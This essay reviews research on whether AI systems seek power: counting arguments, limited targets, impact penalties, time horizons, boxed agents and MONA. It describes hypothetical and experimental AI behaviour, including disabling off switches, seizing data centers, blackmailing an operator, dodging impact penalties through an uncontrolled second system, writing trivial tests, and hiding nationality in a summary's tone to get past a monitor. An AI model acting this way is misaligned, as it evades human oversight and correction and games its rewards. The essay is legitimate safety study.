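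Gum is an easy case for Sharadin, but Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. This matters less if people deliberately choose such goals, as when a customer tells an agent to make as much money as possible. His other reply, which applies in that case too, is that extreme resources may be more useful than moderate ones, but trying to get them is harder and can fail in more damaging ways. This reply is weaker against Arbital's condition about joules, which compares whole plans and so already includes the difficulty and risk of getting the energy. Whether most goals meet that condition is still an open question.

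### How much the power-seeking theorem shows

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad points out that a system might equally try to avoid shutdown so that it can help people or save the whales.

Thorstad also thinks designers could use the theorem to steer an agent toward a harmless outcome. The robot with an off state and 1,000 other final states should nearly always avoid being switched off. He would replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland contains 9,000 final states, then by the same counting argument the robot should end up there 90% of the time.

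If this would work, the danger is easy to fix. If it wouldn't, presumably because a sophisticated system would treat different ways of counting sheep as nearly equivalent, then we can predict little about what the system will do from the number of states. This is a serious problem for the counting argument, since the theorem doesn't determine how finely to divide the world into states. Defenders of the argument could reply that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter for real objectives, such as the number of paperclips. But that reply relies on facts about real objectives as well as on the count.

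Thorstad's remaining objection is that the share of reward shuffles favoring an action doesn't show how likely an agent is to take it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make robbery the better choice, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the share of shuffles that favor a crime. Neither fact makes him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks a superintelligent system, even with imperfect training, could reliably learn that disempowering humanity is worse than switching itself off.

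He supports this by asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, but it suggests that such a system could understand what people want.

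### A decision tree with three outcomes

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the idea that Gallow and Thorstad criticize. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He too assumes a rational agent with random goals, but he doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He requires only that no outcome is favored in advance, that no set of values is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

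A decision tree begins with a choice between staying put and acquiring a tool, and ends in a red, blue or green outcome. Tarsney's four notions of power correspond to different relations between what the two branches offer. The numbers in the third row are from his example, and the others are invented.

| Notion of power | If the agent stays put | If it acquires the tool | Chance it acquires the tool |
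|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Choose red or blue | Choose red, blue or green | 2/3 |
| Interiority | One-third chance of each | Raise any one color's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others | Certain |
| Permuted inclusion | 1/2 red, 1/3 blue, 1/6 green | Choose 1/3 red, 1/2 blue, 1/6 green, or 1/6 red, 2/3 blue, 1/6 green | 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | 60% red, 20% blue, 20% green | Choose blue for certain, or an even chance of blue and one other color | 69% |

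With inclusion, the tool lets the agent do everything it could do before and something more. Acquiring the tool is strictly better when green is the best outcome; otherwise the agent is indifferent and picks at random. With interiority, the tool widens the agent's range in every direction, so any agent that prefers some colors to others will acquire it.

The permuted versions ignore which color is which. In the third row, swapping red and blue turns the lottery from staying put into one of those the tool offers. The tool therefore gives more power in this sense, but it is better only for agents that prefer blue to red, which is half of them. In the last row, the swapped lottery lies strictly inside the range the tool offers. Tarsney proves that this always makes acquiring the tool more likely than not. (The figure of 69% assumes that the colors' values are independent and uniformly distributed.)

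Tarsney argues that survival usually gives an agent more power in the inclusion sense, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly the same results as if it were dead. Money, energy and computing power may expand the range of outcomes it can reach in every direction, though he admits that saying they help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealization. Real choices rarely fit inclusion or interiority exactly, since most ways of gaining power close off some other option.

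He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/4 and leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers to rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 prefers to boost the good one, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts which one agents will choose.

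Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no situation is better for any agent. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But such power doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's.

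### Price, risk and opposition

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a reply to Gallow, treats people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal. It derives the direction of the resulting incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what a system will do. Whether a system acts on the incentive depends on what it would gain, what it would have to give up and how likely it is to fail.

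Suppose an agent values red at 1, blue at 0.5 and green at 0. If it stays put and each color is equally likely, its expected value is 0.5. A tool that raises red's chance to 1/2, with blue and green still equally likely, increases this to 0.625. If a failed attempt to get the tool leads to green, trying is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 20%. The table gives results for other numbers.

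| Value of staying put | Value if the attempt succeeds | Cost of trying | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 (absolute power) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 (absolute power) | 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 1 (absolute power) | 0 | 5% |

Both sides can accept this arithmetic. Like Bostrom, Tarsney allows that acquiring more may not be worthwhile, since serious downsides or an already comfortable position may deter a system from seeking even absolute power. The two sides disagree about which row is realistic for a very capable system. Bostrom expects that with mature technology, expansion will require few resources. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that expansion would have few downsides for a superintelligent system is assuming something about its desires.

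That reply works well for drawbacks such as lost time or harm to people, which matter only to a system that cares about them. It works less well for the risk of failure, which depends mainly on how capable the system is and how well others can resist it. Tarsney thinks his results may predict relatively little in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power. He expects them to predict more if some system has a good chance of getting such power. Even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would, he adds, be more than enough to worry about.

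## Whether a limited target limits the effort spent on it

Whether seizing power is worth the risk depends partly on how much a system still has to gain. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible always has more to gain. If the goal is instead to make exactly one million, it seems the system should stop after the millionth.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a limited target might not limit the effort spent on it. A reasonable system told to make a fixed number of paperclips never gives zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted or have a faulty sensor. Its expected score is its probability of success, so counting again gives it a higher expected score than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group discussion of the book, applies the same reasoning to a goal of ten paperclips. Arbital's *Low impact* uses the fable of the Sorcerer's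 Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep pouring water into a full cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full.

Recounting a pile of paperclips is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem if the system can make its count more reliable by adding cameras and computers and doing more research into how its senses might be wrong. Bostrom makes exceptions for systems with special motivations, such as accepting any result that is good enough, and for goals that also penalize very wide-ranging effects.

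### Targets, ceilings and budgets

Only a limited budget directly limits a system's effort, because it restricts what the system may use while pursuing its objective. A limited target restricts what the system has to bring about, here a million paperclips, and a ceiling restricts how high its score can go. Writers on this subject often treat these three limits as one.

A score can have a ceiling even when its target is unlimited. If n is the number of paperclips, the score n ÷ (n + 1,000,000) is 0.5 at one million paperclips and 0.999 at 999 million. It never reaches 1, so making more paperclips always raises it. A goal of making exactly one million paperclips, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has both a limited target and a ceiling. A system pursuing it can still raise its expected score by making success more certain.

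A ceiling on the score gives a system much less reason to gamble. Suppose a system has made its target of a million paperclips, with a one-in-a-million chance that it made an error. It could try to take over the world's industry, with a 1% chance of making 10²⁰ paperclips and a 99% chance of losing everything. If every paperclip counts, the attempt is worth 10¹⁸ paperclips on average, a trillion times what the system already has. If the system is scored only on whether it has exactly a million, a takeover can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, so it isn't worth trying unless the chance of losing the paperclips is even smaller.

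This protection works only if the system is already almost sure to succeed by ordinary means. Minsky's Riemann machine also had a limited target, since one proof is enough. But suppose its existing computers gave it a 10% chance of finding a proof, and a planet's worth of computers would give it a 90% chance. Trying to take over the planet would then be worthwhile even with an 88% chance of failing and never finding a proof.

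### When checking stops

Suppose the chance of error starts at one in a million, each check halves it, and the system can correct any mistake it finds. The first check adds half a millionth to the probability of success, the second adds a quarter of a millionth, and so on. All the checks together can't add more than one millionth, but each adds something, so the system never stops checking if checking has no downside.

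Now suppose each check uses resources worth one billionth of the value of success. The ninth check gains about 1.95 billionths, more than the resources it uses. The tenth would gain only about 0.98 billionths, so the system stops after nine, leaving a doubt of about two in a billion.

It is optimistic to assume that every check halves the doubt, because a second count with the same camera can't reveal that the camera is faulty. Suppose instead that the system has to double its number of machines to halve the doubt, so that m machines reduce it to 0.000001/m. If each machine carries a penalty of c, the same calculation as for the chess computers gives the best number of machines as the square root of 0.000001/c.

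| Cost of each check or machine, as a share of the value of success | Checks, if each one halves the doubt | Machines, if doubling them halves the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |
| One billionth | 9 | 32 |
| One trillionth | 19 | 1,000 |
| One trillionth of a trillionth | 59 | 1 billion |

The target is the same in every row, so the cost must be what limits the effort. How quickly the doubt shrinks also matters. If each check halves it, making checks a thousand times cheaper adds only ten more. If the doubt shrinks slowly, a nearly free machine leads to an enormous number of machines. (A doubt that nothing could reduce gives the system no reason to do anything.)

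### Where the cost comes from

The downside of extra effort can restrain a system only if it affects something in the system's objective. If the objective counts only paperclips, for example, the electricity bill doesn't matter in itself. Designers can add a penalty for resource use to the score, as Drexler recommends. Without one, the downside has to come from delay, interference with other goals or risks to the goal itself.

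People probably stop short of counting their change fifty times because they have other goals. But a system with several limited goals might achieve all of them, and then it would have nothing left to do except check that it had succeeded.

Even a penalty that covers every computer the system uses may not reflect the harm to other people. If the system delays patients' test results by recounting its paperclips on a hospital's computers, the penalty may lower its score by only a billionth.

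A fixed budget stops the checking only when the money runs out. A system allowed to spend $20 has no reason to save any of it, so it might spend whatever is left on recounting. A dollar limit also doesn't cover anything the system takes without paying, and neither does a charge for rented computers.

### A quart of milk

Gallow gives the example of a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow uses the example to show that some goals give a system no reason to do these things, and doesn't suggest it refutes a claim about what most goals reward.

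If the value of the milk halves every hour, each minute of delay reduces it by just over 1%. A minute of preparation is worthwhile only if it shortens the trip by more than a minute or improves the chance of success by more than about 1%, so it would never make sense to spend years building data centers.

However, the system could start checking after the delivery. It may have gone to the wrong house or brought cream by mistake, and it could still make another trip. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it made a mistake, and could correct it within an hour, checking is worth up to half a millionth of the original value. A day after the delivery, the possible gain is down to about six in a hundred trillion. That is still more than nothing, and the goal gives the system nothing else to do, so urgency doesn't prevent endless checking afterwards, even though it rules out long preparations.

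One fix is to reward the system for finishing, for instance by deducting a billionth from its score for every second it keeps running. If each check takes a second, it again stops after nine. But the deduction depends only on running time, so a system that could run a million checks at once would lose only one second's deduction. It would have to acquire the computers quickly, which might be hard for a delivery robot but easy for a system already connected to a large network.

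### Limiting both amount and time

If the goal is to deliver a quart of milk within the next ten minutes, checking after the deadline is worth nothing, because the system can no longer change the result. The same is true of making a million paperclips by midnight. Limiting both the amount and the time removes the reason for endless checking, even without a penalty for using resources, as long as the score ignores everything after the deadline.

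A recurring target might also limit effort. Suppose a system has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the world's computers would reduce the chance of a miscount this year by one in a billion, but would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking people into closing the factory for ten years. On average, the system would gain a billionth of a year's success and lose a hundredth, so it should leave the computers alone.

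But a recurring target also gives the system a reason to protect its ability to meet future targets. Suppose that every year there is a 1% chance that people will close the factory for good. Over the next century, the system can expect to meet about 63 of its 100 yearly targets. A takeover that secured all 100 would be worth attempting if its chance of success were above 63%, even if failure meant making no more paperclips. A recurring target might therefore encourage the system to seize resources for security, even though it discourages seizing them to check the count.

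The argument from risk also applies to a single batch of paperclips. *AGI is likely to be cautious* suggests that even a system far smarter than humanity might hesitate to take over the solar system, because unknown physics could ruin its plan or hidden adversaries could notice its energy use and destroy it. The essay concedes that a system might consider these dangers so unlikely that it would go ahead anyway. That seems plausible for a system with an open-ended goal, which has a great deal to gain. But a system that has already made its million paperclips and checked them nine times has only about two billionths left to gain, so it would need to be almost perfectly sure that nothing could go wrong before going ahead.

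This is a good reason to expect a limited target to be safer than an unlimited one, especially while people can still resist. It applies more strongly to dramatic seizures than to gradual expansion, because each step of a gradual expansion, such as renting one more server, carries little risk for the system.

### Penalizing impact

Several researchers have tried to make large effects on the world costly in themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose this score:

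U = u − μ · R

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily that impact counts. The proposal is for u to have a ceiling that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that it can't gain enough from the task to justify a large impact, and for R to have no ceiling, so that a larger impact always brings a larger penalty.

The system measures its impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody managed to switch it on. One proposal uses billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and has the system estimate how much being on changes their probabilities. Recounting its paperclips would probably have little effect on any of these probabilities, but turning a continent into counting machines would almost certainly change many of them.

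Choosing μ is difficult. Designers could start with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the system might stay idle for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next, with no useful range in between. A useful range may not exist. News that the system had done anything could influence economic policy or the future of AI, so any action might count as a large impact.

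One option is to exempt the system's answer from the penalty, but the answer could then be dangerous. In a more elaborate scheme, two systems each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each plans as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its answer would have very little effect. Because both are on, the laser hits the asteroid and saves the planet. This works only if neither system finds out that the other is on.

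### Preserving what the system could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how an action changes what the system could achieve afterwards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a set of extra goals, which can be random. It doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty for becoming better or worse able to achieve them:

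score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is now the reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the system could expect for extra goal i after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The sums run over all the extra goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a paperclip system has three extra goals and could expect 10 points for each if it did nothing. Taking over a data center would raise these values to 40, 30 and 20. The changes add up to 60, and dividing by the original total of 30 gives 2. If λ is 0.5, the penalty for the takeover is 1 point, as much as success is worth, and the takeover would only remove a one-in-a-million doubt about success. Even a recount that lowered one of the three values from 10 to 9 would bring a penalty of about 0.017, which is far more than it could gain, so the system would stop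 without checking.

The penalty counts increases in ability because of cases like shutdown. A system that avoids being switched off can do more than one that is off, so a penalty that counted only decreases would not apply to avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning system got a crate stuck in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. A version of the method that planned nine steps ahead avoided all of these side effects. The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough to make a simpler version behave cautiously. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to larger simulated worlds and avoided many side effects with a single random extra goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted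 the penalty to language-model agents, partly because the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

### How the penalties fail

The simpler version failed the off-switch test because of how it treats delay. Suppose the only extra goal gives one point for every step the system stays on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. People will switch the system off unless it disables the switch within two steps. It can expect 250 points if it disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing now, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The formula therefore counts disabling the switch now as a change of only 1, even though the real choice is between staying on permanently and being shut down almost at once. The version that planned ahead passed because it compared the results of doing nothing for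 several steps. The same flaw could make the formula underestimate the effect of other ways of gaining power, if the system could just as easily begin a moment later.

Another failure comes from comparing the world with one in which the system never acted. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as an impact. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A deadlier example, from Arbital, is a system that cures cancer and then causes other deaths to keep the death rate unchanged.

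Other comparisons have their own problems. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that a system that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to undo changes other people make. Comparing each action with doing nothing from now on, as Turner and colleagues do, avoids this but treats inaction as harmless, even though a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a curve will crash. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found that rewarding a system for keeping future tasks possible can also lead it to interfere with other people's irreversible actions. They remove this incentive, at least in worlds without chance events, by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

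The measure of impact matters as much as the comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) criticizes a measure that asks only whether the system could restore the world to its earlier state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no penalty. A purely physical measure, such as the amount of mass displaced, could be much worse. In an example that Naiff and Goel discuss, a system's actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will eventually shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everyone would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Designers therefore need to specify which changes matter to people, which is part of the work they hoped to avoid by using a penalty.

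Naiff and Goel explain that a system can also get around a penalty for increasing its own power by building a second system that it doesn't control. The second system can then gather resources to recount the paperclips while the first stays as weak as before.

A penalty can bring back the endless effort it was supposed to prevent. Arbital mentions a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. A system with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. Arbital also describes a system that spreads across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been if the system had never existed. Minimizing impact is itself an open-ended objective if the system can always reduce its measured impact by doing more.

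Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, presents it as a way to reduce impact and not as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

### Which limits hold

A target of exactly one million paperclips doesn't by itself limit the effort a system spends on reaching it. It does cap the score, so the system has little reason to risk seizing resources when ordinary means will almost certainly succeed and people can still fight back. A penalty for effort directly limits how much the system checks that it has met the target, but only if the penalty covers resources it takes from others as well as those it buys. Impact penalties are meant to cover both, and they work in small simulated worlds, but nobody has yet found a measure of impact without serious loopholes. Setting a deadline as well as a fixed amount removes the reason to keep checking forever, but doesn't limit effort before the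 deadline.

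## Whether a short time horizon removes the reason to gather resources

A system whose objective ignores results after a deadline can still have reason to gather resources before it. Gathering them means giving up some reward now to get more later, so it is worthwhile only if the extra reward arrives before the deadline. A firm that will close on Friday, for example, has no reason to start building a factory on Monday.

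How far ahead a system plans matters too. *Agent Design Space*, part of an AI textbook, calls this the planning horizon and notes that people work hard now to get a holiday next year, while dogs plausibly don't. A system that plans only as far as Friday won't start on the factory either, even if its objective counts next year's sales.

### When gathering pays

Suppose a system earns 1 point per step. It could instead spend 20 steps gathering resources, earning nothing, and then earn 10 points per step. If its objective stops counting after T steps, gathering first earns 10 · (T − 20) points and working from the start earns T. Gathering earns more when T is above about 22.2. With 22 steps, gathering earns 20 points and working earns 22, but with 23 steps, gathering earns 30 and working earns 23.

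Other objectives have no final step but weight each step's reward γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. The total is then 1/(1 − γ) without gathering and 10 · γ²⁰/(1 − γ) with it. Gathering gives the larger total when γ²⁰ is more than one tenth, which means γ is above about 0.89. At that discount factor, a reward loses half its value for every six steps it is delayed.

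The two kinds of horizon respond very differently if the resources are worth more.

| Points per step after gathering | Gathering pays if the discount factor is above | Fewest steps for gathering to pay with a fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 21 |

A fixed end at 20 steps rules out this investment no matter how large the payoff. Discounting never rules it out completely, because a large enough payoff makes it worthwhile at any discount factor above zero. Designers who expect a system to gain enormously from gathering resources should therefore prefer a hard cutoff.

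Both conditions are stated in steps, not hours. A manager who makes one decision a day reaches 23 steps after about three weeks. A program that makes ten decisions a second reaches 23 steps in 2.3 seconds and 36,000 steps in an hour. A deadline that seems short to the people who set it may therefore be long for the system.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up every way of gaining resources. A fast program might rent or break into a thousand servers within minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build however quickly the program thinks. A one-hour deadline would therefore remove the reason to build a factory but not the reason to acquire servers. To know whether a deadline is short enough, designers would have to know the system's quickest worthwhile way to gain resources, and a more capable system may find a quicker one.

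### Discounting and keeping options open

The power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues also depends on the horizon. In the earlier example, a robot at a fork could go left to state A or right to a junction leading to B, C or D, and it went right with probability 3/4 because only the long run counted. Now suppose it discounts. Going left earns A's reward at every step. Going right earns the junction's own reward J for one step and the best of B, C and D after that. Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ, the robot goes right if

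A < (1 − γ) · J + γ · max(B, C, D)

With the same random rewards as before, the chance that the robot goes right equals the average of the right-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. The robot goes right half the time if it cares only about the next step, 62.5% of the time if γ is 0.5, and close to 75% of the time as γ approaches 1. With 1,000 final states on the right and A as the off state, the robot avoids being switched off about 75% of the time with a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 99.9% without discounting.

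Turner and colleagues point out that a completely short-sighted agent has no bias either way when rewards have the same distribution everywhere. Their conjecture about accumulating resources concerns discount factors close to 1.

A short horizon removes the bias towards keeping options open, but it doesn't create a bias against doing so. If staying on gives more reward at the next step than switching off, even a robot that considers only that step will stay on.

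### An agent in a sealed room

One way to deal with a fast system is to keep it from reaching anything worth investing in before its horizon ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a "boxed myopic" agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, and the episode ends when the operator leaves the room.

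The agent in the sealed room can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after it has received all the reward it cares about, so taking over a data center can't help it. This holds even if the agent makes a million decisions per second, whereas a short deadline alone might still leave an agent that fast enough time to gather resources and benefit from them.

The argument assumes that the seal holds for the whole episode. If the agent could send a signal out, it might recruit help and seize control of its own reward before the operator left. The argument also assumes that the agent understands its situation, since a mistaken agent might believe that outside events affect its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter deal with this by making the agent favor models of the world that use little memory. They assume that any accurate model that would give the agent a reason to influence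 the outside world uses more memory than the true one.

Given these assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. They also prove that, with a probability designers can make arbitrarily close to 1, the agent eventually has no reason to seek power outside. Their evidence for the memory assumption is thin. They note that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. They have only informal arguments about the agent's early behavior, and no real computer could run the algorithm. The result shows that an exception to instrumental convergence is possible in principle.

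The operator is still in the room, and the agent has a reason to convince the operator whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter don't consider this very dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can be better prepared next time. They could, for example, ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal.

They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the operator could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving, so the threat would hardly be credible. That reply covers an operator who recognizes a threat, but not one who carries out a harmful plan without understanding it, as the people running the imaginary paperclip factory might. The agent would have no reason to seek or avoid such harm.

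Few commercial agents work under conditions like these. An assistant that can send email and spend its owner's money has many opportunities to gather resources it can use before an episode ends.

### Restricting long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should restrict agents with long horizons. If developers give a very capable system the objective of maximizing its reward, and at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it can. They argue that any agent that plans over a long period far better than humans do has the same incentive to deceive people and resist control.

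They doubt that testing would reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley research center where Cohen worked, explains that testers can't learn whether an agent would bypass human control without giving it an opportunity to do so. With a sufficiently capable agent, they want to avoid giving it that opportunity. If they make the opportunity obviously fake, they learn little from the agent's good behavior.

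Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting.

A law of this kind would need to define "long-term", and the investment calculation suggests that it shouldn't do so in days or weeks. Under such a definition, a fast agent with an hour to work could fall outside the law and still have thousands of steps in which to gather resources. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes using the extent to which an agent operates autonomously, partly because the computing power used in training is a poor guide to agents that plan while they run. This measure seems closer to what matters, since it concerns how much an agent can do before a person intervenes.

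### Rewarding one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for a way to keep some foresight without a long horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, credits each action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits an action only with that step's reward plus an approval score:

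score(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the 20-step example, gathering earns nothing at first, so the agent learns to gather only if the overseer approves of it.

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, none of which is enough alone. Gathering resources to use later has the same structure, but none of the paper's experiments test it directly.

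In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Given a sorting problem, for example, it tested a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model scored lower during training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

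In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

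In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the rates in the first two rows below from data the original team released, and added a small new trial.

| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
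|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a program that already knew the right behavior. In the last row, Heath replaced that program with simple models that had learned to tell intended behavior from cheating. The agent never cheated, but it also rarely did anything useful, so it may have been too incapable to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might bring back the useful behavior, the cheating or both.

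Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid and found that longer horizons made cheating more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, the agent started to cheat only at longer horizons. The investment calculation predicts this pattern. The researchers add that designers usually won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

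### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one that optimizes the whole sequence. In the programming and loan tests, the lower reward was an improvement because the other agent's extra reward came from cheating. But the method discards good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get a move as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37 this way. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which could do only limited harm, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

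A short time horizon also doesn't prevent tricks that pay off immediately, such as flattering a user, writing code that lists the expected answers instead of computing them, or making a forecast that changes the data it will be scored on. Each step therefore has to be too small to do unacceptable damage, which may mean very small steps for a very capable system.

The approval score can reintroduce long-run aims. In the loan test, the researchers tried basing approval on outcomes by having a fixed copy of the model finish each task and using its result to score the summary. The agent soon went back to signaling nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision.

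Even an approval score that doesn't depend on actual outcomes can encourage an agent to gather resources. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer estimates future reward perfectly, the one-step agent behaves exactly like one that optimizes over the whole period. With 100 steps to go in the earlier example, gathering first earns 800 points and never gathering earns 100. An overseer who foresees this and cares only about points will approve of gathering, so the agent will gather. MONA mainly shifts the decision about acquiring resources to the overseer, rather than removing the reason to acquire them. This helps if the overseer would notice and reject a harmful acquisition, but not if the overseer is a company that wants growth regardless of the harm.

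### Whether useful work needs a long horizon

People want AI systems to do long jobs, and the systems are getting better at them. The evaluation group METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In this sense, the term describes a model's ability, not how far ahead an objective counts results. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

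The second estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the test tasks are that long, even though METR (2026) had recently increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doublings also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

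METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and that task length doubled every four months in METR's original plot. At that pace, a task length of 12 hours in early March would grow to about 50 hours by late November. At the slower pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, it would grow to about 28 hours. These figures are extrapolations, but either would mean several days of skilled human work, ample time to rent a server or open an account.

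The essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that the ability to do long tasks can't be separated from having long-term aims. On this view, a system that keeps getting past obstacles to a long plan must contain fairly strong optimization that steers the world towards particular states. If so, a short time horizon would make a system safe mainly by making it unable to do long tasks.

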